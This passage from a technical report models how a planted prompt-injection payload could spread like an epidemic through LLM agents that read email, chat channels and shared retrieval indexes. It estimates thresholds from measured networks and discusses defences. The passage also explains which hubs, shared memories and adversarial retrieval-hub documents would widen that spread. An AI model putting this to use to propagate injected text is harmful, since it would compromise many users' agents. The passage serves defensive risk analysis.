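where ℓ(k) varies slowly, meaning that doubling k leaves it almost unchanged once k is large. The distribution can then have any shape at low degrees. They estimated ξ = 1/(γ − 1) with three methods from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If all three estimates exceeded 1/4, which corresponds to an exponent below 5, they called the degrees power-law. If all three exceeded 1/2, the exponent is below 3 and the second moment grows without limit.

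Of the 35 undirected networks, 49% had power-law degree distributions and 29% had degree distributions with an unbounded second moment. The 31 two-sided networks are more like networks that connect agents to resources. In 55% of these, at least one side had an unbounded second moment, but both sides did in only 13%.

The two sets of percentages measure different things. Broido and Clauset asked whether a finite set of degrees looks like a power law above some cut-off, while Voitalov and colleagues asked what the tail would become in a network of unlimited size. Voitalov and colleagues also argue that no hypothesis test can confirm a power law in their sense, because at any sample size some distributions with a different tail produce the same kind of data. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) supports the broader view with a different method. It draws smaller sets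 of nodes from each network and finds that, for many networks, the degree distribution changes with size as a power law's would.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes the dispute to a divide between researchers who think of scale-free networks as ideal objects of unlimited size and those who think of them as real and finite. He believes that most of his colleagues already cared more about whether a tail is heavy than about whether it is a power law. That is the right priority for a payload spreading among a few thousand agents.

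Resting a threshold on a fitted exponent is also risky in practice, because the exponent can change with how the cut-off is chosen. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, analysed 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection with a common automatic rule for choosing the cut-off. Several nodes often share the cut-off degree, and the rule can include some of them and leave out the rest. In 9.9% of the sequences, including nearly all of these nodes instead of none moved the exponent across the boundary at 3. For a co-authorship network of physicists, narrowing the range of cut-offs searched changed the exponent from about 7 to about 4.

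### The largest degree and the threshold

An analyst can see how much the largest degree matters by working through one case. Take an exponent of 2.5, a minimum degree of 1 and a largest degree K, and treat degree as continuous. Apart from a constant that cancels,

⟨k⟩ ∝ ∫₁ᴷ k^(−1.5) dk = 2(1 − 1/√K)

⟨k²⟩ ∝ ∫₁ᴷ k^(−0.5) dk = 2(√K − 1)

Dividing the second moment by the first gives ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = √K, where K is the largest degree. The branching factor is therefore √K − 1, and the SIR threshold is 1/(√K − 1). The threshold is about 0.11 when the largest degree is 100 and about 0.01 when it is 10,000. Summing over whole-number degrees instead of integrating gives 0.15 and 0.013, so the approximation is of the right order of magnitude.

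According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, the natural largest degree grows as N^(1/(γ − 1)), where N is the number of nodes. With an exponent of 2.5, a network typically needs about 1,000 nodes to have a largest degree of 100, and about a million to have one of 10,000. If neighbours' degrees are uncorrelated, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras say the largest degree grows only as √N, so a hub with 10,000 links would need about 100 million nodes. A company with 5,000 agents therefore can't assume a threshold of 0.01 just because its exponent is 2.5.

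An error in the exponent also changes the threshold considerably. With a largest degree of 10,000, it is about 0.002 for an exponent of 2.2 and 0.05 for 2.8. Calculating the branching factor directly from the degrees avoids this error.

In SIS, the mechanism that sets the threshold also changes at an exponent of 2.5. Below 2.5, the moments of the whole distribution set the threshold, and above 2.5, the largest hub does. At 2.5, both mechanisms give a threshold of 1/√K. An SIS analysis should therefore report √K beside the ratio of moments.

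### Why a lognormal is no reassurance

All moments of a lognormal distribution are finite, so its threshold does not tend to zero as the network grows. It can still be very low. If σ is the standard deviation of ln k, then

⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ · e^(σ²)

A lognormal with an average degree of 10 and σ = 2, almost exactly the one in Clauset and colleagues' tests, has a ratio of about 545 and an SIR threshold of about 0.0018. A finite network usually lacks the rarest and largest hubs, so the table cuts off each distribution at the degree that one node is expected to exceed. Both distributions have an average degree of about 10 before the cut.

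| Nodes | Threshold, power law with exponent 2.5 | Threshold, lognormal with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.0088 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.0045 |
| 100,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0030 |
| 1 million | 0.0030 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |

The lognormal has the lower threshold in networks of up to a million nodes. In larger networks, the power law's threshold is lower because its second moment is unbounded. So although Broido and Clauset found that a lognormal fits most networks at least as well as a power law, those networks can still have very low thresholds.

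The width of the lognormal matters much more than the name of the distribution. With the same average degree but σ = 1, the threshold never falls below about 0.038, however many nodes the network has.

### When a few nodes decide the result

The sample second moment, ⟨k²⟩, varies widely between samples when the tail is heavy. If degrees are independent draws from a power law with exponent 2.5, the sum of their squares is on average only four times the largest square. In networks of 10,000 nodes with a minimum degree of 1, the largest degree would fall between about 220 and 3,400 nine times out of ten. If the average degree is 3, that one node adds between roughly 2 and 380 to ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, so two companies whose agents behave the same way could measure very different branching factors.

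If a log covers every agent, the branching factor for that period has no sampling error, though next month's may differ. If the log omits some agents, they may include the hubs, and no formula can correct for the missing data. In both cases it helps to report the branching factor with a bootstrap interval. To calculate the interval, the analyst randomly draws as many nodes as the network has, with replacement, and recalculates the branching factor. After repeating this at least a thousand times, the analyst reports the range of the middle 95% of results.

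Suppose 9,999 agents have five links each and one agent has 5,000. The branching factor is 458. About 37% of resamples leave out the hub and have a branching factor of 4, while about 8% include it three or more times and have branching factors above 1,100. The interval runs from 4 to about 1,160, which is a clear sign that the result depends on one node.

However, the interval should not be read as a 95% confidence interval. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) explains that the ordinary bootstrap fails for averages of data with infinite variance, because repeats of the largest observation can dominate the resampled sums. Here the data are squared degrees, whose variance is infinite for any power law with an exponent of 5 or less. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) recommends resamples much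 smaller than the original data, which could help for exponents between 3 and 5. At 3 or below, the second moment of the underlying distribution is infinite, so no resampling method can give a confidence interval for it.

Estimating a variance can require a very large sample even when the variance is finite. In the lognormal with σ = 2, half of the second moment comes from nodes with more than about 4,000 links. Only one node in 32,000 has that many, so a sample of 10,000 nodes will usually contain none of them. Bootstrapping such a sample cannot produce any either, because it only redraws nodes already in the sample.

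The analyst should therefore also recalculate the branching factor after deleting the top one, ten and hundred nodes and their links. In the one-hub example, deleting the hub lowers the branching factor from 458 to 3.6 and raises the threshold from 0.002 to 0.28. The higher threshold is the better guide to an SIR outbreak. A payload with a transmissibility of 0.01 that reaches the hub infects about 50 agents from there, then dies out because the hub cannot be infected again.

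With a true heavy tail, the branching factor falls more gradually as the highest-degree nodes are removed. In a typical network of 10,000 nodes with exponent 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, removing the top ten nodes lowers the branching factor from about 20 to 9, and removing the top hundred lowers it to just under 4. These figures do not account for the links that the remaining nodes lose. In a network of 500 agents, the top hundred would be a fifth of all agents, so the analysis should stop at ten.

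For an agent–resource network, the same check applies to each of the two factors in R. The analyst should rank resources by the number of writers times the number of readers, which is the product that appears in the mixed moment.

The table below covers resources, and the agents' factor needs the same analysis. If every link carries text both ways, each resource has as many readers as writers, so the rows with a positive correlation apply.

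| Tail of reader counts | Largest reader count | Correlation between readers and writers | What the analyst may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, such as exponential | A few times the average | Any | The resources' factor is at most a few times the average reader count. Popular resources do not bring the threshold near zero. |
| Heavy, of any shape | Up to 100 | Positive | The factor is at most 100. The threshold may be well below that of a uniform network, but this tail alone cannot bring it close to zero. |
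| Heavy, of any shape | Thousands | Positive, and the factor stays high without the top hundred resources | The threshold is low at the network's present size, whether a power law or a lognormal fits better. |
| Heavy, of any shape | Thousands | Positive, but the factor collapses without the top resource | One resource explains the low threshold. It can cause a single large burst in SIR and repeated reinfection in SIS. |
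| Heavy, of any shape | Thousands | None | The factor equals the average reader count. Hubs can distribute a planted payload widely but do not lower the threshold. |
| Heavy, of any shape | Thousands | Unknown | Reader counts show how many agents one planted payload could reach. They do not determine the threshold. |
| Power law with exponent below 3, clearly the best fit | Grows with the network | Writers in proportion to readers | The threshold should keep falling towards zero as the network grows, if the pattern continues. |
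| Lognormal, clearly the best fit | Grows with the network | Writers in proportion to readers | The threshold may be very low but should level off above zero. |

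## Measured email and messaging networks

Researchers have measured who emails whom since the early 2000s. The networks described here come from people's mail, and the newest data are from 2019, before language-model agents handled email. We can still use the published figures to roughly estimate the branching factor, and as a baseline for studying what agents would change.

### The Kiel University logs

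Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, analysed 112 days of log files from the email server at Kiel University. The logs recorded the sender and recipient of every email to or from a student account. They linked two addresses if an email had passed between them. The resulting network had 59,912 addresses, including 5,165 student accounts, and a mean degree of 2.88.

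The degree distribution followed a power law with exponent 1.81 over roughly a hundredfold range of degrees, then fell off exponentially. Without this cut-off, an exponent below 2 would make the average degree grow without limit as the network grew. For the student accounts alone, the exponent was 1.32 and the mean degree was 14.86.

The two exponents differ because the logs contain all of a student account's mail but only part of anyone else's. If a professor at another university writes to one Kiel student and 30 colleagues elsewhere, the professor has a degree of one in the logs. The measured degrees of external accounts are therefore too low, which makes the overall distribution look steeper than the distribution for student accounts alone.

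Ebel and colleagues also counted senders and recipients separately. The distribution of the number of addresses a node received mail from had an exponent of 1.49, and the distribution of the number it sent mail to had an exponent of 2.03. The students' own recipient counts varied widely but did not follow a power law over a sufficient range, perhaps because the sample was small or because students also sent mail from other accounts. All these exponents come from double-logarithmic plots and predate the tests that Clauset and colleagues recommend, so the moments of the degree distribution are a safer basis for a threshold.

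#### The threshold the figures imply

The paper argues that the threshold must be very low but does not calculate it. A value follows from C′, the paper's estimate of how much clustering the degrees alone would produce:

C′ = (1/(⟨k⟩N)) · (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)² = 0.0187

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the branching factor. Multiplying 0.0187 by 2.88 and 59,912 gives about 3,227, and the square root of that gives a branching factor of about 57. The SIR threshold is therefore about 1/57, or 0.018. These results are calculated here from the published figures, and Ebel and colleagues do not report them. As a check, the value of 3.43 from their formula for the average path length implies a branching factor of about 60.

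A random network with the same mean degree has a branching factor of 2.88 and a threshold of about 0.35. The uneven degrees at Kiel thus lower the threshold about twentyfold.

The true threshold may differ because the formula assumes random wiring. The measured clustering coefficient was 0.156, about eight times C′, and the average shortest path was 4.95 links instead of 3.43. Mail between external addresses, which is missing from the data, could only make it easier for a payload to spread through the wider network.

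#### Three excluded addresses

Ebel and colleagues removed three addresses that had reached a large share of the students, for example with service emails from the computer centre. They regarded the high number of connections at these addresses as an artefact of using logs from a single server that all the students shared.

Excluding the three addresses is reasonable in a study of email in general. But a university studying how a payload would spread among its own students' agents would have to keep such an address, because its emails reach them. If one of the three had exchanged mail with all 5,165 students, including it would raise the branching factor from 57 to about 200 and lower the threshold to 0.005. The lower threshold would apply only if the address also passed on text it received.

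### Address books

In *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2002), Newman, Forrest and Balthrop studied address books instead of messages because many viruses of the time mailed themselves to every address they found there. On a large university computer system, they identified 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days. They drew a link from one user to another if the first user's address book contained the second user's address, and excluded links to people outside the system.

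The number of address books in which a user appeared followed an exponential distribution, and the number of entries in a user's own book followed a stretched exponential. Neither followed a power law. The researchers found address books for only 4,581 users, with 12.45 entries on average. Across all users, the average was 3.38 links in each direction.

Users with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's books, with a correlation of 0.53. For a directed network, the branching factor is ⟨jk⟩/⟨k⟩, where j counts incoming links and k outgoing ones. Newman and colleagues do not report ⟨jk⟩, but they do report that a share of 0.00095 of links would run both ways by chance. By their formula, this share is ⟨jk⟩ divided by the number of links, so ⟨jk⟩ is about 54. The calculated branching factor is then 16 and the threshold about 0.06. If the numbers of incoming and outgoing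 links were independent, the threshold would be about 0.30.

The figure of 0.06 is not directly comparable with Kiel's 0.018, because the Kiel calculation ignores the direction of mail and includes outside addresses, while the address-book calculation accounts for direction and excludes outside addresses.

Newman and colleagues also considered a virus that infects everyone in each address book it reaches, and found that it could infect about 54% of users. Protecting users at random reduced this share only slowly, but protecting the roughly 10% with the largest address books reduced it to almost zero.

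### Spam and the direction of mail

Moradi, Olovsson and Tsigas (2010, *Analyzing the Social Structure and Dynamics of E-mail and Spam*) captured a week of traffic on a backbone link of the Swedish university network in March 2010. The full network had 6.1 million addresses, and its degrees did not follow a power law. The network of legitimate mail, which they separated out with a spam filter, had about 510,000 addresses, a mean degree of 2.23 and a power-law degree distribution with exponent 2.4. They suggest that the Kiel data looked scale-free because the logs contained fewer spammers or recorded only delivered mail.

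Much of the difference came from messages that mail servers had rejected. Rejected mail and delivered spam together involved about 5.8 million addresses, while delivered spam alone involved about one million. No agent reads a rejected message, so an exposure network should leave it out. Delivered spam belongs in the network if an agent processes it, even when a person would have deleted it unread.

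An undirected network does not show that a spammer who ignores replies can distribute a payload but not relay one. When Moradi and colleagues ignored the direction of each email, 69% of the addresses in the legitimate network belonged to one connected group. When they took direction into account, the largest group in which every address could reach every other held only 3%. The true share is probably higher than 3%, because the backbone link carried a smaller share of the outgoing mail than of the incoming mail.

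### What counts as a link

The best-known workplace data come from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Investigators published about half a million of its emails. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corpus has complete mailboxes for only 158 people, most of them senior managers. For everyone else, it contains only the mail they exchanged with those 158 people. The external addresses at Kiel have the same problem.

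Different ways of processing the same emails give very different networks. SNAP's *Enron email network*, from Stanford University's collection of network data, has 36,692 addresses and 183,831 undirected links. Di Cursi and colleagues extracted a similar number of addresses, 35,848, but only 104,449 links, even though they counted each direction separately. Combining the average degree from one version with the second moment from the other would give a meaningless threshold.

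The University of Florida's *Matrix* page lists a norm of 118.4 for the SNAP version. For an undirected network, the norm equals the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, so the SIS threshold is roughly 1/118.4, or 0.008. A random network with the same mean degree of 10 would have a threshold of about 0.09.

A threshold calculation needs the number of distinct contacts each person has, but some studies count messages instead. Hossain, Wigand and Uddin (2015), in *Statistical Network Topology for Crisis Informetrics*, found that ten of 151 Enron employees accounted for about 60% of total degree over 131 days. They measured degree as the number of emails sent, so an employee who sent 500 emails to one colleague would count as a hub despite having a single link. The study is more useful for showing that prominence lasts, since nine of the ten people who most often appeared in the daily top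 ten were also in the top ten for the whole period.

How a payload copies itself also determines which links it spreads along. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* makes this point about viruses, which might take addresses from an address book or search for them elsewhere on the machine. A payload that an agent copies into its ordinary replies spreads along the network of messages. One that makes the agent write to every address it can find spreads to everyone in the address book and stored mail, including people who wrote to the agent and whom it never answered.

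### Workplace email in 2019

Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, analysed internal email at Microsoft in May 2019. Their network covers 196,832 employees and has 24.6 million directed links from sender to recipient. Employees had an average of 250 incoming and outgoing links combined, with a standard deviation of 402. A few "super-senders" wrote to tens of thousands of colleagues.

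The fitted power law had an exponent of 3.8, and the researchers found that 69 of the company's 88 teams were not scale-free by Broido and Clauset's method. The mean and standard deviation give a ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1 of about 895, which implies a threshold of 0.0011, still lower than Kiel's. This calculation treats every link as two-way and counts pairs of colleagues twice if they wrote to each other.

A directed calculation avoids both problems. The numbers of senders and recipients per employee had a correlation of 0.66. Combined with the standard deviation of their sum, this limits ⟨jk⟩/⟨k⟩ to at most about 380, so the threshold is at least 0.0026. A random directed network with the same average of 125 recipients would have a threshold of 0.008. The hubs therefore lower the threshold by a factor of three at most. Most of the difference from Kiel comes from ordinary employees having many contacts.

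Links were also more common within teams. On average, about 9% of pairs within a team exchanged email during the month, compared with 0.2% of pairs from different teams. But there were far more pairs from different teams, so about three-quarters of all linked pairs crossed a team boundary, and a payload would have had many routes out of the team where it started.

Filtering for strong relationships can show who works closely together, but it would hide most of these routes, and a payload may need only one email. For a visualisation, Josephs and colleagues kept only pairs that had written in both directions and exchanged at least 30 emails. The largest connected part of the filtered network still contained 94% of the employees but only 3% of the links.

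Hubs cannot have as many contacts in smaller organisations. *G-35N0C email-Eu-core*, from atlas.gregas.eu, describes email among 1,005 members of a European research institution, with an average degree of 50 and a maximum of 546. The branching factor cannot exceed the largest degree minus one, so the threshold is at least 0.0018 whatever the other degrees are.

The table compares the four networks for which the published figures allow a threshold calculation. All the thresholds are arithmetic from those figures.

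| Network | Date of data | Calculation | Implied threshold | Random network with the same mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel email (Ebel and colleagues) | 2002 or earlier | SIR, undirected | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| University address books (Newman and colleagues) | 2002 or earlier | SIR, directed | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Enron email (SNAP) | Mostly 2000–2001 | SIS, undirected | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Microsoft email (Josephs and colleagues) | May 2019 | SIR, directed | At least 0.0026 | 0.008 |

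The Microsoft data are the most recent and cover a whole company, but they are more than seven years old. In 2026, Di Cursi and colleagues still described public email data sets as scarce and used Enron as their example of ordinary workplace mail.

### Mailing lists and chat channels

Zou, Towsley and Gong, in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense*, criticise the address-book study for leaving out mailing lists. In May 2002 they examined more than 800,000 Yahoo! groups, with between 4 and more than 100,000 members each, and found that group sizes had a heavy-tailed distribution. They conclude that email as a whole probably has a heavy tail too, because anyone who has a list's address, even someone with a short address book, can in effect reach all its members.

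The simulations represent the email network as links between users, which reintroduces the problems of projection. In an agent–resource network, a mailing list is a resource that relays text between its subscribers only if they are allowed to post to it.

The Microsoft data contain only monthly totals for each pair of employees, so they do not identify mailing lists. Josephs and colleagues could not tell a mass email to 5,000 people from 5,000 individual emails, so they could not remove mass mailings. The difference affects how much an outbreak spreads in its first steps, because a filter that stops one mass email prevents all 5,000 exposures.

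Chat channels are much like mailing lists on which every member can post. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Slack Channels Ecology in Enterprises*, collected 4,300 public Slack channels from the research and development department of a multinational IT company, covering March 2016 to March 2019. They sorted a random sample of 100 channels into categories and published the average channel size for three of the categories.

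| Type of channel | Channels sampled | Average members | Average number who had posted | Average messages | Average messages from bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 32 | 11 | 14 | 356 | 52 |
| Social | 10 | 84 | 93 | 3,059 | 65 |
| IT support | 8 | 177 | 140 | 4,537 | 1,397 |

The number of people who had posted in a channel can exceed its membership because people leave. The two numbers are close in all three types of channel, so large channels had many writers as well as many readers. The 50 channels have about 52 members on average, but a member picked by choosing a membership link at random shares the channel with at least 124 others on average. That is the resources' factor if every member reads and posts. The figure is a minimum because it is calculated as if all channels of one type were the same size, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much the sizes varied.

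These figures exclude private channels and cannot establish whether channel sizes have a heavy tail. But software was already a major source of messages in some channels, years before language-model agents could have answered them. Bots sent about 31% of the messages in the IT support channels.

### What changes when agents read the mail

#### Shared inboxes

Suppose 20 support workers each correspond with 500 customers. Together they add 20 × 500², or 5 million, to the sum of squared degrees. If one agent with a shared memory takes over all their mail, it corresponds with 10,000 customers and adds 100 million. Merging accounts of equal size multiplies their contribution by the number of accounts, even though nobody sends any additional email.

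The agent is a hub only if text can pass from one customer's case to another's. If it starts every case with an empty context and keeps no memory, a payload from one customer can reach only that customer and anyone else copied on the thread. The mail log looks the same either way, so an analyst also needs to know how the operator has set up the agent's memory.

#### Automatic indexing

Automatic indexing can reconnect the cases. If the agent searches old messages whenever it drafts a reply, a payload that one customer sent in March can enter an answer to another in June. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested this kind of retrieval with email assistants. An assistant may also retrieve a paragraph from an indexed newsletter months later, even if the user never read it.

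#### Replies without human delay

In the simulations by Zou and colleagues, spread depends on how often users check their email and how likely they are to open an infected attachment. An agent that processes every message on arrival has almost no checking delay, and it can read a payload in the message text without opening an attachment.

Faster replies can raise transmissibility, though they do not lower the threshold. If an operator cleans infected accounts after one day, a person who answers a fifth of their messages within a day can pass the payload to at most a fifth of the people who write to them in that time. An agent that answers immediately could pass it to all of them.

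Agents that replied to every sender would also add links. At Microsoft, only 31% of directed links had a matching link in the other direction, and these replies would make every link two-way. If existing two-way pairs are spread evenly among employees, the branching factor would rise from at most 380 to about 750. Super-senders would change most. Many of them now mainly distribute text, but they could also relay it if thousands of agents replied and another agent read those replies.

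#### Permission to send

An agent that can only draft emails passes on a payload only if a person approves the draft. If people approve 30% of contaminated drafts, transmissibility falls to 30% of its previous value. Restricting an agent to email within its own company removes its outside links, and restricting it to replying to the original sender removes most routes to new recipients. Logs of human email don't show these limits, because people can usually write to anyone.

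### Whether a human email graph can stand in

A human email graph is a reasonable substitute if each agent serves one person and reads and sends only the mail that person would have. But not everyone will have an agent. If a random 10% of Microsoft's employees had one, and people without agents did not forward the payload, each agent would have a tenth as many agent contacts. The branching factor would fall from at most 380 to at most 38, and the threshold would rise to at least 0.026.

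However, adoption is unlikely to be random. Josephs and colleagues found that employees higher in the hierarchy had more email contacts on average. If a company gave agents to its executives first, the branching factor would fall by less than if it gave the same number of agents to employees at random.

Measured email networks are the worst substitute for agent networks when agents take on roles that no single person had. Suppose Microsoft added one agent that exchanged email with 20,000 employees and kept one memory across all those exchanges. If the branching factor is at its upper limit of 380, this agent would raise it by only about 4%, because the network is already dense. An agent that exchanged email with all 196,832 employees would raise it to about 1,900. At Kiel, where most addresses had few contacts, an agent that corresponded with 5,165 students was enough to more than triple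 the branching factor. As with any threshold that depends on one hub, these figures are a better guide to SIS models than to SIR models.

Human email data can show which employees' assistants would have the most contacts and how densely a workplace is connected, but they cannot be used to calculate the threshold for a company that uses shared support agents, automatic replies or a common index.

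## Which documents retrieval stores return, and to how many agents

In a company's shared index, how many agents read a document depends on how often searches rank it near the top, not on how many agents have permission to open it.

### How a search creates contacts

Before any queries arrive, software splits each document into passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An index stores the embeddings so that software can find similar ones quickly. When an agent sends a query, the same embedding model converts the query into an embedding, and the software places the k most similar passages in the agent's context. *Cache-Craft* (Agarwal, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2025) reports that k is between 5 and 15 in most production systems.

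If a store returns five passages per query, a passage that ranks sixth for a thousand queries reaches no agent through those queries, even if every agent is allowed to open it. The resource node should therefore be the passage, not the document. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) describes a store at the Wyoming Department of Transportation where documents average 26 passages in one category and 1,406 in another. A payload in one passage of a long report does not reach an agent whose query matches a different passage.

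### Ten thousand queries

Suppose agents send 10,000 queries to a store of 10,000 one-passage documents, and each query returns five documents. That makes 50,000 results, so if they are spread evenly, each document is returned five times.

In a skewed case, a document's share of the slots is inversely proportional to its popularity rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives the combined share of the top M of N documents as H_M/H_N, where H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The top document then fills about 5,100 slots, so just over half of all queries return it. The top 100 documents fill 53% of the slots. If queries return documents at random in these proportions, about 3,200 documents never appear.

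The reader counts also depend on how many agents sent the queries. In the table, r is the number of different agents that retrieve a document, and agents do not differ in what they search for.

| Agents | Slots | Readers of the top document | Average readers | ⟨r²⟩/⟨r⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, with one query each | Even | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000, with one query each | Skewed | About 5,100 | 5 | About 860 |
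| 100, with 100 queries each | Even | About 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 100, with 100 queries each | Skewed | 100 | 2.9 | About 25 |

With 100 agents, no document can have more than 100 readers. The average number of readers per document also falls in the skewed case, because the store keeps returning popular documents to agents that have already read them.

### Why some passages keep appearing

Some passages, such as instructions for resetting a password, are retrieved often because many people need them. Others are retrieved often partly because of the geometry of the embeddings. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed that in high-dimensional data a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, an effect they called *hubness*.

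Their measure is the *k-occurrence* N_k(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. For a retrieval store, the equivalent is the number of queries that return x in the top k. The skewness of these counts is

S = E[(N_k − μ)³]/σ³

where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few points have very high counts.

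For 10,000 random points with normally distributed coordinates and ordinary (Euclidean) distance, skewness at k = 5 was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. The skew arises because some points happen to lie slightly nearer the centre of the data than others, so they are closer on average to all other points. Radovanović and colleagues proved for normally distributed data that this difference in average distance grows with the number of dimensions. Real data form clusters, and the hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres. Points far from any centre become *antihubs*, which appear in few or no neighbour lists.

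Across 50 real data sets, however, skewness correlated more strongly with the estimated number of dimensions the data actually occupied (0.80) than with the nominal number (0.62). An embedding of 3,000 numbers may therefore produce little more hubness than a shorter one.

The distance measure also matters. Many text stores use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024) counted how often searches pass through each point in an index on their way to the results. With Euclidean distance, the counts became more skewed as dimensions increased, but with cosine distance they were not dramatically skewed even at 1,024 to 1,536 dimensions. These counts don't measure how often each point is returned, and results can still be skewed with cosine similarity. Radovanović and colleagues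 used it for six text collections, represented by word counts, and found skewness between 1.2 and 8.8.

### Measurements on recent models and systems

Two studies measured k-occurrence with real queries at k = 10. *HypRAG* (2026) used 6,980 queries and 100,000 text passages from MS MARCO, a collection built from web searches. It compared ways of *pooling* (combining the embeddings of individual words into one embedding for the passage). *MINER* (2026) used 8,231 text queries to search 3,248 images.

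| Collection and method | Slots per item | Skewness | Never returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, one marker's embedding stands for the passage | 0.7 | 141.4 | 97% |
| Text, average of the word embeddings | 0.7 | 71.3 | 74% |
| Text, pooling designed to keep passages apart | 0.7 | 17.0 | 62% |
| Images, original scores | 25 | 2.35 | 1.6% |
| Images, corrected scores | 25 | 1.80 | 0.4% |

The text test had too few slots to return every passage, and a random spread would have missed about half. The first row is still extreme, because about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 slots. The text test used research models with 149 million parameters, so commercial embedding models may behave differently.

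*HypRAG* also reports that GTE, a publicly available embedding model, returned the same generic passages for every query about a consumer electronics manual. This is hard to reconcile with GTE's average answer-relevance score of 0.69 on that manual. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) embedded musicians' descriptions of piano performances and found significant hubness in several text-embedding models but little in BGE.

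The moments needed for a threshold calculation cannot be calculated from skewness, because skewness ignores scale. If one document in 10,000 has all the readers, skewness is about 100 whether that document has one reader or a million. *GICDM* (2026) describes a more useful measure, which divides how often the top 1% of points appear by how often the average point appears. In the skewed example, this ratio is 53.

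#### Concentration in use

Researchers who want to speed up retrieval by caching popular passages have measured concentration more directly. Agarwal and colleagues studied a production system that answers questions about a business software product from its user manuals. *RAGCache* (2024) and *ContextPilot* (2025) used public question sets. The table's last column gives the share of slots for the same top percentage in the skewed example.

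| Questions | Most popular passages or documents | Share of requests or retrievals | Skewed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business software help, in production | Top 5% | 60% | 69% |
| MMLU | Top 3% | 60% | 64% |
| MultihopRAG | Top 20% | 79% | 84% |
| NarrativeQA | Top 20% | 57% | 84% |
| QASPER | Top 20% | 50% | 84% |

The skewed example is therefore somewhat more concentrated than these systems, though the studies do not all count the same way. The question sets also reflect their makers' choices. In *Shared Disk KV Cache Management for Efficient Multi-Instance Inference in RAG-Powered LLMs* (2025), answering half the questions took 3% of the documents for one set and 31% for another.

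The production figures are the best evidence that popular passages have many different readers. Agarwal and colleagues found that 94% of passage reuse occurred across users. But we can't tell from a percentage for the top 5% how many readers the single most popular passage has, and that number can dominate the second moment.

Embedding geometry cannot explain all of this concentration. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, ran 101,093 real queries through five search methods on 8.8 million passages. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every passage gets equal exposure and close to 1 if one passage gets all of it. The coefficients ranged from 0.39 to 0.47, and BM25, a keyword method that uses no embeddings, had the highest. Chang and colleagues argue that some inequality arises because some documents are relevant to more queries. Their coefficients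 presumably leave out passages that no query returned, since even random retrieval would give about 0.49 across the full collection.

#### Repeated queries

Repeated queries further concentrate reads on a small share of documents. In the logs of two search engines in *Capacity Planning for Vertical Search Engines* (2010), the most common 1% of queries made up 41% and 59% of requests. *Retrievability in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2023) ranked items by how retrievable they were, with and without repeated queries, and for one type of item the two top-1,000 lists overlapped by only about 31%.

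Repeated queries add readers only if they come from different agents. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) approximates a reader count by weighting each query by the number of users who sent it, but it counts a user twice if they find the same item through two queries. Agents might repeat one another more than people do. Fifty reporting agents built from one template could send the same search every morning, and all fifty would read the same passages.

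### What reducing hubness achieves

Most correction methods lower the scores of items that are close to many queries. *MINER* does this using the neighbourhoods of both queries and images. It cut the share of images that no query returned by three-quarters, but the most popular image still appeared for 182 queries, down from 212. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) rescales all the scores together and suppresses the largest hubs more effectively than an earlier correction. *HypRAG* changes the pooling, which takes effect earlier, when the model creates the embeddings.

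These methods improve search results, but they do not reduce the number of slots. If a correction removes a popular passage from one query's results, another passage fills the slot. In the example with 100 agents, spreading the skewed slots evenly would raise the number of read links from about 29,000 to 49,000. The correction would remove hubs but add contacts, because each agent would see a wider range of documents.

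Corrections and detection are more useful against a planted document that is returned for many unrelated queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) presents a scanner that found 90% of such documents when it could flag 0.2% of a store, and all of them when it could flag 0.4%. In a store of a million documents, flagging 0.4% leaves 4,000 documents to check.

### How permissions divide a store

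The number of agents that share an index ranges from one to tens of thousands. *PerCache* (2026) describes phone assistants whose stores hold one person's data and serve only that person. *RAGPulse* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a university question-answering system that has served more than 40,000 students and staff. Its index has a global database, databases for particular tags and personal databases, so a policy in the global database could reach far more readers than a note in a personal one.

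Dividing a store limits its hubs but doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of readers per document. Suppose the 10,000 agents and 10,000 documents in the example are split evenly among ten departments, and each agent searches only its own department's documents. Each department then has 5,000 slots for 1,000 documents, so the average is still five. But the top document in a department has about 670 readers instead of 5,100, and a payload can leave the department only through an agent that uses another store or channel. If the software instead searches the whole store and then discards documents the agent isn't allowed to see, some slots stay empty and the average falls.

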